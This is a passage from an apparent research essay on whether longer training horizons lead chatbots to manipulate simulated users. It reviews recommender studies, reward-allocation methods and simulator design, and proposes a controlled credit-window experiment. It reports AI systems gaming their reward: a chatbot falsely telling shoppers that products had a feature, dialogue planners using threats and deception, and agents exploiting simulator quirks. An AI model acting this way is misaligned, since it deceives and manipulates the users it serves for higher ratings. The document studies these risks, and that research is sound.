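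A much smaller simulation in the same paper comes closer to isolating the horizon. A program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds ½ to its present reward, while cooperating adds 1 to its next reward, so cooperating gives more reward only if at least two steps count. When only the present reward counted, the program almost always defected. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which adjusted the program to increase its total reward over the last T steps. When this layer used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, the program learned to cooperate only if T was greater than one.

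The environment and the rewards stayed the same, and the behaviour appeared once the window was long enough for it to increase the total reward. The program learned to give up some reward now for more later, which the kind of manipulation in Bob's story also requires. But there was nobody to manipulate, because the program can influence only a record of its own last move.

The same simulation also showed that a horizon of one does not guarantee myopic behaviour. Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, did so in 10 of 30 runs in which only the present reward counted. The researchers had to start those runs in a particular way, and without this the program always defected. Their explanation is that a program that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too. Its cooperative moves therefore tend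 to coincide with the rewards earned by earlier ones, and the method attributes those rewards to the present move.

### Users who become easier to please

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) directly compares a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. Each simulated user's preference is a direction, written as an angle, and each item of content has a direction too. If u is the user's preference and x is the item, engagement is the dot product uᵀx, which is highest when the two point the same way. The user picks an item with probability proportional to p(x) × exp(β uᵀx), where p(x) is how common the item is in the recommended list and β is how reliably the user picks what they like. If β is zero, the user picks at random from the list.

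Preferences then change by a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people choose convenient tastes. At each step, the user guesses from the current list what future lists will contain. The user then moves towards preferences that such content would satisfy, but also gives weight to their present preferences.

The users all start with preferences near 130°. The researchers made β, which sets how predictably a user chooses, depend on those preferences, with a local peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users towards a peak. When the recommendations were random, users drifted towards one peak. Both trained recommenders pushed them towards the other, and the long-horizon one did so much more strongly.

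The table shows total engagement in four conditions. The first row measures each chosen item against the user's preferences at the time. The second measures the same items against the preferences the user started with, and the third against those the user would have had with random recommendations. In the two penalised conditions, the researchers trained the recommender on all three measures with equal weight.

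| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its content had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. Here the longer horizon clearly produced a larger preference shift, and one that the users would not have welcomed beforehand.

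With the penalty, the comparison reverses, and the long-horizon recommender does better than the myopic one by both the initial preferences and the undisturbed ones. Only the reward has changed. A longer horizon helps the system pursue whatever the reward favours over time, whether that is changing people's preferences or leaving them as they were, so it is not harmful in itself.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that this may not happen in real settings. They also compared only one short horizon with one long one, so their results cannot show at what horizon influence becomes worthwhile. Williams and colleagues cite *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans (2023) as another empirical demonstration of incentives to manipulate.

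These recommender studies are now mainly of historical interest. The recommender in the 2022 study could choose among only six kinds of list, whereas a chatbot can flatter, lie or threaten, and no equation specifies in advance how each sentence will affect the reader. The studies support the claim that a longer horizon produces more influence if that influence reduces reward now but increases it by more later, and if the algorithm is good enough to discover this. They don't show whether ordinary conversation offers opportunities for this kind of influence.

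### The ten-turn trial

Williams and colleagues could have tested this, because their chatbot could write anything and their users could react to it. But their ten-turn runs were only exploratory, and they were unstable. They take the instability as a sign that their algorithm doesn't optimise well enough over many turns, and they still expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

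The trial would probably have come out the same way whether or not a longer horizon encourages manipulation, so it provides little evidence against such an effect.

One reason is that every message in a selected conversation gets the same label. That label is a fair guide to each message in a two-turn conversation, but in a ten-turn conversation, one message may have determined the outcome while the other nine get the same label without having contributed to it.

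Delayed strategies are also harder to find through exploration. The one-turn chatbots could become harmful gradually because slightly more indulgent replies got slightly better ratings, but a delayed strategy may have no such gradual path. Suppose it takes three particular messages in a row, and the untrained chatbot writes each of them one time in twenty. All three would then appear in one conversation in 8,000. At 160 conversations per environment in each round, that is about once every 50 rounds. Training would also make the first message rarer if it annoys the user on its own, as the first push annoys Bob.

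A longer horizon may also have had little left to add. In therapy-talk, the chatbot behaved harmfully within a single turn in nearly all conversations of the worst kinds, which left almost no room to detect an increase. And because Williams and colleagues never wrote a user who resists at first and rewards the chatbot later, it is unclear whether any strategy in their simulation needed ten turns to work.

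The paper also describes a conversation's score both as the sum of its ratings and as their average, so it is unclear which was used. The choice could matter a great deal over ten turns, because users have more chances to leave early.

Suppose one user rates every reply 5 and stays for ten turns, while another rates every reply 9 and leaves after two. The first conversation scores higher if ratings are summed (50 to 18), but the second scores higher if they are averaged (9 to 5). Since no rating is below 1, every extra turn increases a sum, and the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations would consist largely of the longest ones. Training would then teach the chatbot to keep people talking, perhaps by making them feel guilty about leaving. Averaging would instead give the chatbot an incentive to get users to leave when their next rating is likely to be poor, much as the recommender of Krueger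 and colleagues could gain by driving away unpredictable readers.

These are two different ways of gaming the score, and a judge that checks for encouragement of drug use might miss both. The experiment code is public, so someone could check which rule the ten-turn runs used.

### Rewarding a message and rewarding a conversation

More recent work offers better tools for this kind of training. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which a language model does tasks such as finding out what a simulated user wants, planning a trip for them, or guessing what they are thinking of. They varied how rewards are distributed, at two levels, to find out which way trains the most capable assistant.

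At the level of the single turn, they tried four rules for how much reward each message gets:

- its own turn's reward, unchanged;
- the same constant for every message;
- its own reward plus the later ones, with each later reward counting for less;
- its own reward on a curved scale, so that small amounts of progress still count.

The third rule sets the horizon explicitly. If r_t is the reward for turn t, the message at that turn receives r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, a message gets credit only for its own turn, which is myopic training, while at γ = 1 the rewards of all later turns count in full.

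Each conversation's score was either the sum of its rewards or the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The training algorithm runs several conversations from the same starting point, uses their scores to set a baseline for the group, and reinforces what did better than that baseline.

The two discounted formulas look alike but affect slow strategies differently. Suppose a chatbot receives its only reward, 1, at turn five, and γ = 0.8. The turn-level rule gives the opening message 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 instead of the zero it would get if later rewards weren't counted, so it encourages messages that prepare for a later success. The conversation-level rule scores the whole conversation at 0.41 instead of the 1 a plain sum would give, so it encourages getting the reward sooner. A researcher who wanted to lengthen the horizon would therefore need to check the discounting at both levels.

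Qian and colleagues found that the choice of conversation-level score mattered more than how they distributed reward among the turns. They also found that when each message received only its own turn's reward, as in the myopic condition, there was often too little to learn from and training quickly collapsed. In the ten-turn trial, the long-horizon training failed instead. If either condition fails to train, a difference in manipulation between the two could reflect that failure rather than the horizon.

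In PersuadeGym, one of the eight environments, the model's assigned task is to change a simulated user's attitude with arguments. Because the model is told to persuade, this environment can't show whether a chatbot would discover manipulation as a way to win approval. Neither the ten-turn trial nor *UserRL* isolates the effect of the horizon on manipulation.

Simulators that rate every message could at least reduce the shortage of rewards. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations to produce a private verdict before each user message, including a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. Assistants trained on these scores did about as well as assistants trained with a separate judge model, using less than half the computation. An experimenter could use such scores to train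 a myopic chatbot and a far-sighted one on equally frequent feedback.

### What else grows with the horizon

The simplest way to lengthen the horizon is to let conversations run longer. Longer conversations make credit harder to assign, as in the ten-turn trial, and also change several other things that could be mistaken for a horizon effect or hide one.

A longer conversation contains more messages, and so more chances to do harm. If 2% of a chatbot's messages are manipulative regardless of its training, 2% of its one-turn conversations and 18% of its ten-turn conversations will contain a manipulative message. Longer conversations also provide more training data. Williams and colleagues label 20 conversations per environment in each round, which gives 20 messages to learn from if each conversation has one turn and 200 if each has ten. After the same number of rounds, a chatbot trained on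 the longer conversations would therefore have changed more, for reasons unrelated to planning ahead.

More turns also give the chatbot more information about the user. In Williams and colleagues' study, the chatbot needed a second turn to identify gameable users when the opening messages held only subtle cues. Better targeting can make a chatbot more harmful to gameable users even if no message has a delayed payoff. An experimenter who compared one turn with ten would see more targeted harm and might attribute it to the longer horizon, when the actual cause was the extra information about users.

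The simulator's mistakes also matter more in long conversations. Random errors in single ratings partly cancel out over ten turns, but a consistent bias adds up. The simulator also reads its own earlier messages before writing the next one, so an odd reaction at turn two can affect everything after it. Some error is certain, since the ratings from the simulators that Naous and colleagues tested correlated at only 0.37 to 0.49 with the reference ratings. A language model had inferred those reference ratings from real conversations.

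The 2022 recommender study provides a rare measurement of where such errors occur. Carroll and colleagues knew the true equations of their users, but they also trained a second simulator to learn users' behaviour from records of past recommendations and choices. They then trained long-horizon recommenders on this learned simulator and scored them with both the learned simulator and the true equations. For the penalised recommender, the sum of the three measures was 15.15 with the learned simulator and 15.52 with the true equations. For the unpenalised one, which moved users much further from their original preferences, the sum was 7.17 with the learned simulator but 3.36 with the true equations.

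The learned simulator was therefore least accurate about the recommender that manipulated people, and made it look better than it was, though it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. Similar errors are plausible in other simulations, because a manipulative system takes people into states that were rare in the records. If a longer horizon leads a chatbot to influence people more, it may also make the simulation's estimates of harm less reliable.

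Some of these changes would exaggerate a horizon effect and others would hide it, and nobody knows by how much. A comparison of one-turn and ten-turn conversations is therefore hard to interpret, whatever the result.

### An experiment that varies only the horizon

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by keeping the conversations the same and changing only how much of the future counts during training. Every chatbot would have ten-turn conversations with the same simulator, from the same opening prompts, and would receive a rating at every turn. Users would not be able to leave early, so the sum and the average of the ratings would rank conversations identically. The chatbots would differ only in the *credit window* k, the number of ratings, starting with the current one, that count towards each message. With k = 1, training is myopic even though the conversation continues, while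 with k = 10, all ten ratings count towards the first message. Researchers could vary the discount factor instead, and the turn-level rule in *UserRL* already does this calculation.

All the chatbots would then have the same number of turns in which to misbehave and to learn about the user. The simulator would have the same opportunities to make errors, although a chatbot that learned to manipulate might still lead it into conversations that it simulates less reliably.

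A total of ten ratings is larger and more variable than a single rating, so the length of the window could still change how strongly each round of training alters the chatbot. To prevent this, the researchers would need to put the totals on a common scale, separately for each turn, because fewer ratings follow a message near the end.

Rescaling does not remove the extra noise, so another control would help. The researchers could train some chatbots with a long window but take the later ratings from a different conversation. These chatbots would learn from equally variable totals, but their actions could not affect the later ratings. If they became as manipulative as the others, planning ahead could not be the reason. Krueger and colleagues tried something similar, which they call *context swapping*. They rotated programs among copies of the environment so that each program's investments benefited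 the next program. This removed most of the far-sighted behaviour in their small simulations, but it did not help in their news simulation, where the copies grew too different from each other.

The researchers also need to plant a delayed strategy in the experiment to test whether training can find one. It should be harmless and separate from the manipulation they want to measure. For example, the chatbot could ask the user to answer a short questionnaire about their preferences. A rule in the code, rather than a language model's judgement, would lower that message's rating by 2 points and raise each later rating by 1 point. The rule would apply only to the first questionnaire in a conversation. With a window of k turns, asking at the start changes the total rating by −2 + (k − 1) = k − 3.

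| Credit window (k) | Gain from asking at the first turn | Should training favour it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | No |
| 2 | −1 | No |
| 3 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | Yes |
| 10 | 7 | Yes |

The horizon must be at least four turns for the questionnaire's gain in reward to exceed its loss. If training uses a discount factor γ instead of a window, γ must be above roughly two-thirds. Training could reinforce such questions only if the untrained chatbot already asked them now and then.

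If the chatbots with long windows never learn to use the questionnaire, the training is too weak, and a failure to find manipulation means nothing. The ten-turn trial had no such check. If chatbots with a window of one or two turns learn to use it, the supposedly myopic training is not myopic, perhaps for the reason Krueger and colleagues found in Q-learning. If only chatbots with windows of about four turns or more learn to use it, the training works as intended, and the researchers can look at what happened to manipulation.

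They could also look at when the manipulation occurs. With the longest window, using the questionnaire no longer brings a net gain from turn eight, when only two later ratings remain to make up for the initial loss. A chatbot that had learned about the delayed gain would therefore use it early or not at all. Other manipulation that sacrifices immediate ratings for higher ones later should also become less common towards the end of the conversation, while flattery that earns an immediate good rating should be as common in the last message as in the first. The pattern might be less clear in practice, since language models often repeat a learned behaviour where it no longer helps. But if manipulation increased with the length of the window and was concentrated in the early turns, that would be hard to explain without a horizon effect.

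The researchers would have to repeat each condition with several random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. Q-learning went wrong in a third of the runs by Krueger and colleagues. If a training method misbehaves that often, three runs will all look fine about 30% of the time. Thousands of test conversations with one trained chatbot can't make up for this, because they all depend on the same training run. Five windows with ten seeds each would take 50 training runs, which is practical with a model as small as the one Williams and colleagues used.

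Manipulation might not rise steadily as the horizon gets longer, because the three ways in which the horizon can matter work in different directions. Some kinds of manipulation may become more common while others disappear, so the researchers should try several windows. A chatbot with a short window might lie about a booking, while one with a long window might be honest about the booking but encourage the user to depend on the chatbot. A single harm score could show no change between the two, so the researchers would have to count each kind of behaviour separately.

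## How do the simulator's settings decide which influence pays?

Varying the credit window would show whether training can find influence that earns reward later. Whether any such influence exists depends on the simulator, and a small model with made-up numbers illustrates how strongly.

Suppose a chatbot can use its first turn to try to influence the user, for example by suggesting that her friends don't really understand her. The attempt annoys her and lowers the first rating by c. With probability p it works, and every later rating is then higher by g. If it fails, the later ratings are the same as they would have been anyway. Over H turns, the expected gain is

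−c + p g (H − 1),

which is positive when H exceeds 1 + c/(p g). With c = 2 and g = 1, H must exceed 5 if p = 0.5, and 21 if p = 0.1. At a horizon of ten turns, the attempt gains 2.5 points on average if p = 0.5 and loses 1.55 if p = 0.05. The same ten-turn training would therefore reward influence in one simulator and punish it in the other.

The model so far assumes that a successful attempt works forever. Suppose instead that the effect lasts for one later turn and then survives each further turn with probability 1 − d. The expected number of higher ratings is no longer H − 1 but

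(1 − (1 − d)^(H−1)) / d,

which never exceeds 1/d, however long the conversation. If p g/d is no larger than c, the attempt doesn't pay at any horizon.

| Chance of success (p) | Forgetting (d) | Shortest horizon at which the attempt pays | Expected gain at ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | +2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 9 | +0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Never | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 22 | −1.10 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 42 | −1.55 |

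A discount factor γ works much like forgetting, because both make distant turns count for less. In a conversation that never ends, with p = 0.5, an attempt at influence raises the chatbot's expected discounted reward only if γ is above 0.8 when the effect is permanent, or above about 0.95 when the effect fades with d = 0.2. Letting the chatbot try again after a failure doesn't shorten the break-even horizon, because a retry has fewer turns left to make up for the reward it gives up.

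The designer who chooses c, p, g and d therefore decides, before training begins, at which horizons influence increases total reward. In a testbed built from language models, these values also depend on what the chatbot writes, since a clumsy attempt may never work. But the designer still determines how users respond to each message, and training can only search for the messages that earn the most reward with those users.

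Researchers could estimate in advance the break-even horizon for one scripted attempt at influence. They could run the attempt in several hundred conversations and compare the ratings turn by turn with those from matching conversations that leave it out. If the trained chatbot started to manipulate users at a shorter horizon than this estimate, it would have found a better method than the scripted one.

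### Who gives in, and who can tell

In the model, p is an average over all the users whom the chatbot can't tell apart. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, with a 50% chance of giving in, and nobody else ever gives in. If the chatbot can't recognise the susceptible users, p is 0.01 and the break-even horizon is 202 turns. If it can, the break-even horizon is six turns with those users, and the chatbot has no reason to try with the others. A clue in a user's profile, such as the gullibility that Williams and colleagues wrote into some profiles, can therefore change the effect of the horizon as much as a change in the users' psychology can.

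Designers also choose what users are susceptible to. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for training AI agents, orders simulated users by complexity, from cooperative ones with a task to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones. The rewards become more complex too, from a single measure of task success to separate reward models for each new layer of behaviour. Flattery can't raise the reward when a user only wants a flight and the reward only measures whether she gets it, but it may when her mood affects the rating. Making users more realistic can therefore create opportunities for manipulation that a simpler simulator lacks.

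Mistakes about susceptibility matter most when influence rarely works. If the true value of p is 0.45 and the simulator uses 0.5, the break-even horizon is six turns in both cases. If the true value is 0.05 and the simulator uses 0.1, the break-even horizon is 22 turns in the simulator but 42 in reality. Most attempts to change someone's mind in conversation presumably fail, so a testbed for preference shifts is likely to be in the range where small errors in p greatly change the break-even horizon.

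### Users who leave or push back

A user who dislikes an attempt at influence may leave. Suppose the attempt drives away a fraction q of users, who would each have given an average rating of b per later turn. If training adds up the ratings, the expected gain per later turn falls from p g to p g − q b. With p = 0.5, g = 1 and b = 5, losing one user in ten cancels the whole gain. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the loss grows with the number of turns as fast as the gain does. If the simulator's users never leave, this loss is missing from training.

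People can also stay but become less attentive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares users who do this with users who don't. In the paper's model, an opinion is a number between −1 and 1, and a platform recommends the same content, u, at every step. If the user clicks, her next opinion is αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u, where x₀ is her original opinion and x is her current one. If she doesn't click, the recommendation has no effect, and her next opinion is an average of x₀ and x, weighted by α and β.

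A *passive* user always clicks. A *reactive* user clicks less over time, either on a fixed schedule until she stops, or only when her opinion has moved further from x₀ than she will tolerate. Suppose α and β are both 0.2, the user starts at −1, firmly against some proposal, and the platform keeps recommending content at +1 however she behaves. If she is passive, her opinion settles at +0.5, in favour of the proposal. If she clicks less on a fixed schedule until she stops, her opinion returns to −1. If she clicks less only when her opinion has moved too far, it ends up no further from −1 than she will tolerate.

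The equations partly guarantee this result, because anyone who stops clicking drifts back to her original opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify this drift with hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change, and they cite surveys in which people make strategic choices about recommended content. A model in which everyone clicks on everything rests on a less plausible assumption about people.

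In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh add random clicking and a social network. If constant clicking would push the reactive user past her tolerance, her probability of clicking falls to zero. She then returns to her original opinion if she has no friends, but only part of the way if she has passive friends, because they pass on the platform's influence. In the example above, if she listens to one passive friend who also started at −1, the friend settles at +0.5 and she settles at −0.25, although she has stopped clicking. A testbed that simulates each user alone leaves out this indirect influence, as well as friends who might talk her out of a bad idea.

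Resistance can require foresight from the user too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who choose between tempting content that holds their attention longer and content they value more. The algorithm recommends whatever keeps them engaged. If the tempting content holds a user for 20 minutes and the valuable content for 10, she has to refuse the tempting content more than half the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by recommending the valuable content. She gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses, in return for better recommendations later.

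Shirali proves that users have a critical planning horizon. Those who plan further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards what they value, while the algorithm steers the others. A signal of disapproval that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can make the critical horizon much shorter. This horizon is the user's counterpart to the chatbot's break-even horizon. A simulated user who rates each message by how she feels at that moment has no foresight, so she cannot defend herself in this way. If researchers give the chatbot a longer horizon but leave its users like this, they are testing it only on people who don't plan ahead.

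### When the user finds out

Influence that raises reward over ten turns may stop doing so over a longer horizon if the user discovers its consequences. In the small model, suppose that influenced users regret it after the tenth turn and give each later message one point less than they otherwise would have. With p = 0.5 and no forgetting, attempting influence then increases expected reward only at horizons from 6 to 14 turns. The simulator's settings determine whether users ever come to regret the influence.

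In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rater knows how things turned out. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see which of the three products had the feature. A larger language model played the shopper, chose a product or none, and rated the chatbot's service. Depending on the condition, it gave its rating either straight after the conversation or after learning something about the outcome, such as whether the product had the feature.

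The researchers measured the shopper's true utility separately from the ratings. It was −1 if the shopper bought a product without the feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid. When training used immediate judgements, ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, none of the products had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that two did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

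Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios and prewritten chatbot replies. Ratings ranged from 1 to 5, and buyers could return the product after learning whether it met their needs.

| Result with human participants | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
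| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots look equally good if you compare only the first row. The shopping was imaginary and there were only ten scenarios, but the differences in the other rows are large.

Waiting for the outcome lengthens the horizon without adding turns to the conversation, because the judgement now includes something that happens afterwards. In this experiment, the longer horizon made the chatbot more honest, and it might do the same in booking-assistance if the simulation continued until the traveller reached the airport. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome can be inaccurate as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, because then the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

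A ten-turn testbed could therefore show that longer horizons increase manipulation or reduce it, depending on whether the designer has the simulated user receive the product on turn eight.

### Which model plays the user

A researcher can change the result by having a different language model play the user, even if the prompts stay the same. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied four *dialogue planners*, programs that choose a strategy for each turn of a conversation, such as making a counter-offer, while a language model writes the words. The study used three tasks: haggling over a price, supporting someone in distress and persuading someone to donate to charity.

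All four planners relied on a narrow set of strategies, and the two trained with reinforcement learning tended to be the narrowest. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is zero if a planner always uses the same strategy and rises as it spreads its choices more evenly. In the charity task with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, asking the model for a suitable strategy gave an entropy of 2.08, while using a trained planner called PPDPP gave 0.26.

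To find the source of this narrowness, Huang and colleagues varied which language model filled each of three roles: the planner's own side of the conversation, the user, and the critic that judged success. Three models for each role gave 27 combinations per planner, and 324 experiments across all planners and tasks. They then scored how similar the strategies were between each pair of combinations, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same mix).

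Changing only the user's model in the haggling task gave a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4, while changing only one of the other two models gave 0.6 to 0.8. In emotional support, changing the user's model lowered the similarity to between 0.1 and 0.3. So a planner trained with a seller simulated by GPT-4.1 learns to haggle differently from one trained with a seller simulated by another model, even when the task and critic are the same.

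The size of this effect is a little uncertain, because reinforcement learning results vary somewhat between runs and the paper gives no similarity figure for two runs with the same three models. But chance alone would not explain why the user's model mattered so much more than the other two. The paper's account of the critic is also inconsistent, because it reports less similarity in the charity task than in emotional support but then explains why critics should agree more in the charity task.

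Huang and colleagues gave simulated users a wider range of personalities, based on standard personality traits and decision-making styles, but this did not reduce the planners' bias. The bias score was higher with personas in all 36 comparisons. The researchers suggest that a clearly defined character is easier to exploit. For example, a user described as an emotional thinker may respond reliably to emotional appeals. However, a note to the same results reports no statistically significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with 36 increases out of 36, so it is safer not to conclude that personas made the bias worse.

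In a further experiment, the researchers added threats, shaming, deception and similar tactics to the planners' options. Over ten rounds of training, two of the planners used these tactics more and more, and success rates often rose as they did. In one negotiation, a seller wants at least $550 for a sofa and loveseat. The buyer calls the set dated, warns that the seller may end up paying movers to take it away, and finally demands it for $420 or no deal. The seller gives in. A real seller might have stopped replying before the final demand. Huang and colleagues attribute the seller's weakness to the compliance that GPT models learn in training. In the small model, this means that p is too high and q is zero.

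This result shows that a simulated user who won't walk away can make bullying look effective. It isn't evidence that the planners would have invented such tactics, because the researchers gave them to the planners as options and wrote special prompts to get around the models' safety training. They also didn't vary the horizon.

Other evidence suggests that assistant models playing users are too easy to deal with even in ordinary tasks. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-5.5 agent with different users on τ-bench, which tests how well an agent uses tools to carry out users' requests. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users. It succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading commercial models played the user, but only about 48% of the time with two small models not trained for the role. Purpose-built simulators came closer to the human figure, within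 10.3 percentage points. These numbers don't estimate p, because completing a task isn't the same as being persuaded. But the choice of model changed the success rate so much that it may also affect susceptibility.

### Is the experiment circular?

If researchers design simulated users so that delayed influence increases total reward, a chatbot that learns to influence them may show only that the training algorithm works. This charge of circularity is hard to dismiss because, in the small model, anyone can get the horizon effect they want by choosing p, g and d.

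Earlier research on recommender systems had this problem. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) discusses four simulations of *filter bubbles*, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two attributed the narrowing to the recommender and two to the users' own preferences. One of the latter two found that recommendations could prevent the narrowing. The studies differed in so many ways, including how they defined narrowing, that Winecoff and colleagues could not tell why the results conflicted.

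Winecoff and colleagues also spent months reproducing one of the four. It measures how much a recommender makes similar users behave alike, compared with an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. The original researchers had paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their tastes. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired them by their true tastes, which seemed just as reasonable and changed only one line of code among hundreds. Every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did under the original pairing, but two of the algorithms made them less alike under the new one. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) likewise concludes from a review of the field that modelling choices critically shape what such simulations find.

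Defenders of unrealistic simulations reply that one example is enough to answer some questions. Winecoff and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simple agents choose where to live according to who their neighbours are. The model barely resembles a real city, but it shows that one preference held by individuals is enough to divide a neighbourhood. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) similarly argues that simulating deliberately extreme users can reveal the range of a recommender's possible behaviour, even if realistic users are too hard to build.

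Winecoff and colleagues contrast Schelling's model with a working scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. The engineers calibrated its water flows with measurements from the real bay because they wanted to know what would happen there, whereas Schelling only wanted to know what could happen. An experiment with invented users can also show what could happen, but nobody should use it for decisions that depend on predicting what will happen.

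The reply partly works for manipulation. If one plausible user would reward a chatbot for gradually making him dependent, and training finds that strategy, then training can produce manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues had already proved, without simulating any conversations, that a long enough horizon can make such influence rewarding. An experiment can still show, without circular reasoning, whether practical training methods find the strategy, what it looks like in words, and whether safeguards catch it.

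Other plausible users support the opposite conclusion. Shoppers might plausibly judge a chatbot after the product arrives, and with such shoppers a longer horizon reduced deception. Users might also leave when someone tries to manipulate them, and if enough of them do, manipulation isn't worthwhile at any horizon. One plausible user is enough to show that a longer horizon *can* increase manipulation, but not that longer horizons *tend* to, which is what a company would want to know before choosing a horizon.

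The combination of settings must also be plausible. For slow influence to be rewarded, a simulated user must give in, stay in the conversation, remain influenced and not come to regret it. Each of these is believable by itself. But if half of the people who give in would stay, half of those would remain influenced, and half of those would never regret it, only one in eight of those who give in would meet all four conditions. Williams and colleagues' point about small minorities still applies if the chatbot can recognise those few, but someone would then have to show that such people are recognisable early enough in real life.

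### Sweeps and unseen simulators

Researchers can try many sets of numbers instead of defending one. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) recommends simulation partly because it lets them test a wide range of assumptions about how users respond. In the small model with c = 2 and g = 1, such a *sweep* over settings produces a table of how susceptible users must be before influence pays.

| Horizon (H) | Lowest p, no forgetting | Lowest p, d = 0.2 | Lowest p, d = 0.5 |
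|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | Never pays |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.46 | Never pays |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.41 | Never pays |

A comparison of 5 turns with 20 would find a horizon effect only for some of the settings in this table. Without forgetting, p must be between about 0.11 and 0.50. Below that range influence isn't worthwhile at either horizon, and above it influence is worthwhile at both. With d = 0.2 the range shrinks to between 0.41 and 0.68, and with d = 0.5 it disappears. Publishing the whole table would let others check a researcher's claim about which kinds of users are influenced more at longer horizons.

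Sweeps also allow a control. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) notes that a simulator lets researchers switch the users' dynamics on and off while keeping everything else the same. In a chatbot testbed, they could freeze the simulated users' preferences and train the chatbot again. If it behaved just as badly, it would be gaming the users' feedback, since their preferences could not have shifted.

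The credit-window experiment already needs 50 training runs for one kind of user. Testing every combination of three levels of susceptibility and three rates of forgetting would take 450 runs.

A setting that exists only in a prompt is also hard to sweep. A researcher can set p to 0.3 in an equation, but telling a language model to be 30% gullible may not have that effect. Phan and colleagues point to work on a benchmark called RealUserSim, which found that handwritten instructions about a user's behaviour produce exaggerated versions of it, which differ between models. Researchers could instead let ordinary code decide whether an attempt succeeds and have the language model write only the user's words. They would then know p exactly, but they would have to define in advance what counts as an attempt. They could miss methods they had not thought of, which would leave less for the chatbot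 to discover.

Testing with unseen simulators addresses a different problem, in which the chatbot learns the quirks of one model instead of anything about users. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this *user-simulator hacking*. It trained agents with a simulated user at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. The agent with the more predictable user earned higher rewards and earned them faster, which would normally look like better learning. *LOGIGEN* interprets this as a sign that the agent had fitted too closely to that user. It therefore also tested its agents with a different model as the user, and found that more varied simulated users reduced the problem.

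In a broader test, Phan and colleagues trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or their own purpose-built simulator as the user, then evaluated them with nine other simulators across eight environments, including the persuasion environment from *UserRL*. The agents trained with the purpose-built simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, so their advantage is unlikely to come from the quirks of one simulator. If a chatbot's manipulation also worked on all nine, researchers could be fairly confident that it wasn't exploiting an oddity of the model it had trained with.

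A result that holds across several simulators may still not hold for people, because simulators can share the same mistake. In the τ-bench comparison, three commercial models from different companies agreed to within two percentage points, but all were about 20 points too high. A researcher who trained with one and checked the result with the other two would have found close agreement and missed the error. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also tested their assistants with human participants, which can expose such an error. Sweeps have the same limitation. They show what would follow from each value of p and d, but finding out which values are realistic requires measuring how people's beliefs change and for how long.

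## Do simulated users talk and give feedback like real ones?

On average, simulated users don't behave like real ones in ordinary conversations with an AI. They are more polite, reveal more, are easier to please, and differ less from each other than people do. Researchers have mostly compared the two on everyday tasks such as customer service, tutoring and writing, where the AI was trying to help. None of these studies tested manipulation, so any conclusion about it is an inference.

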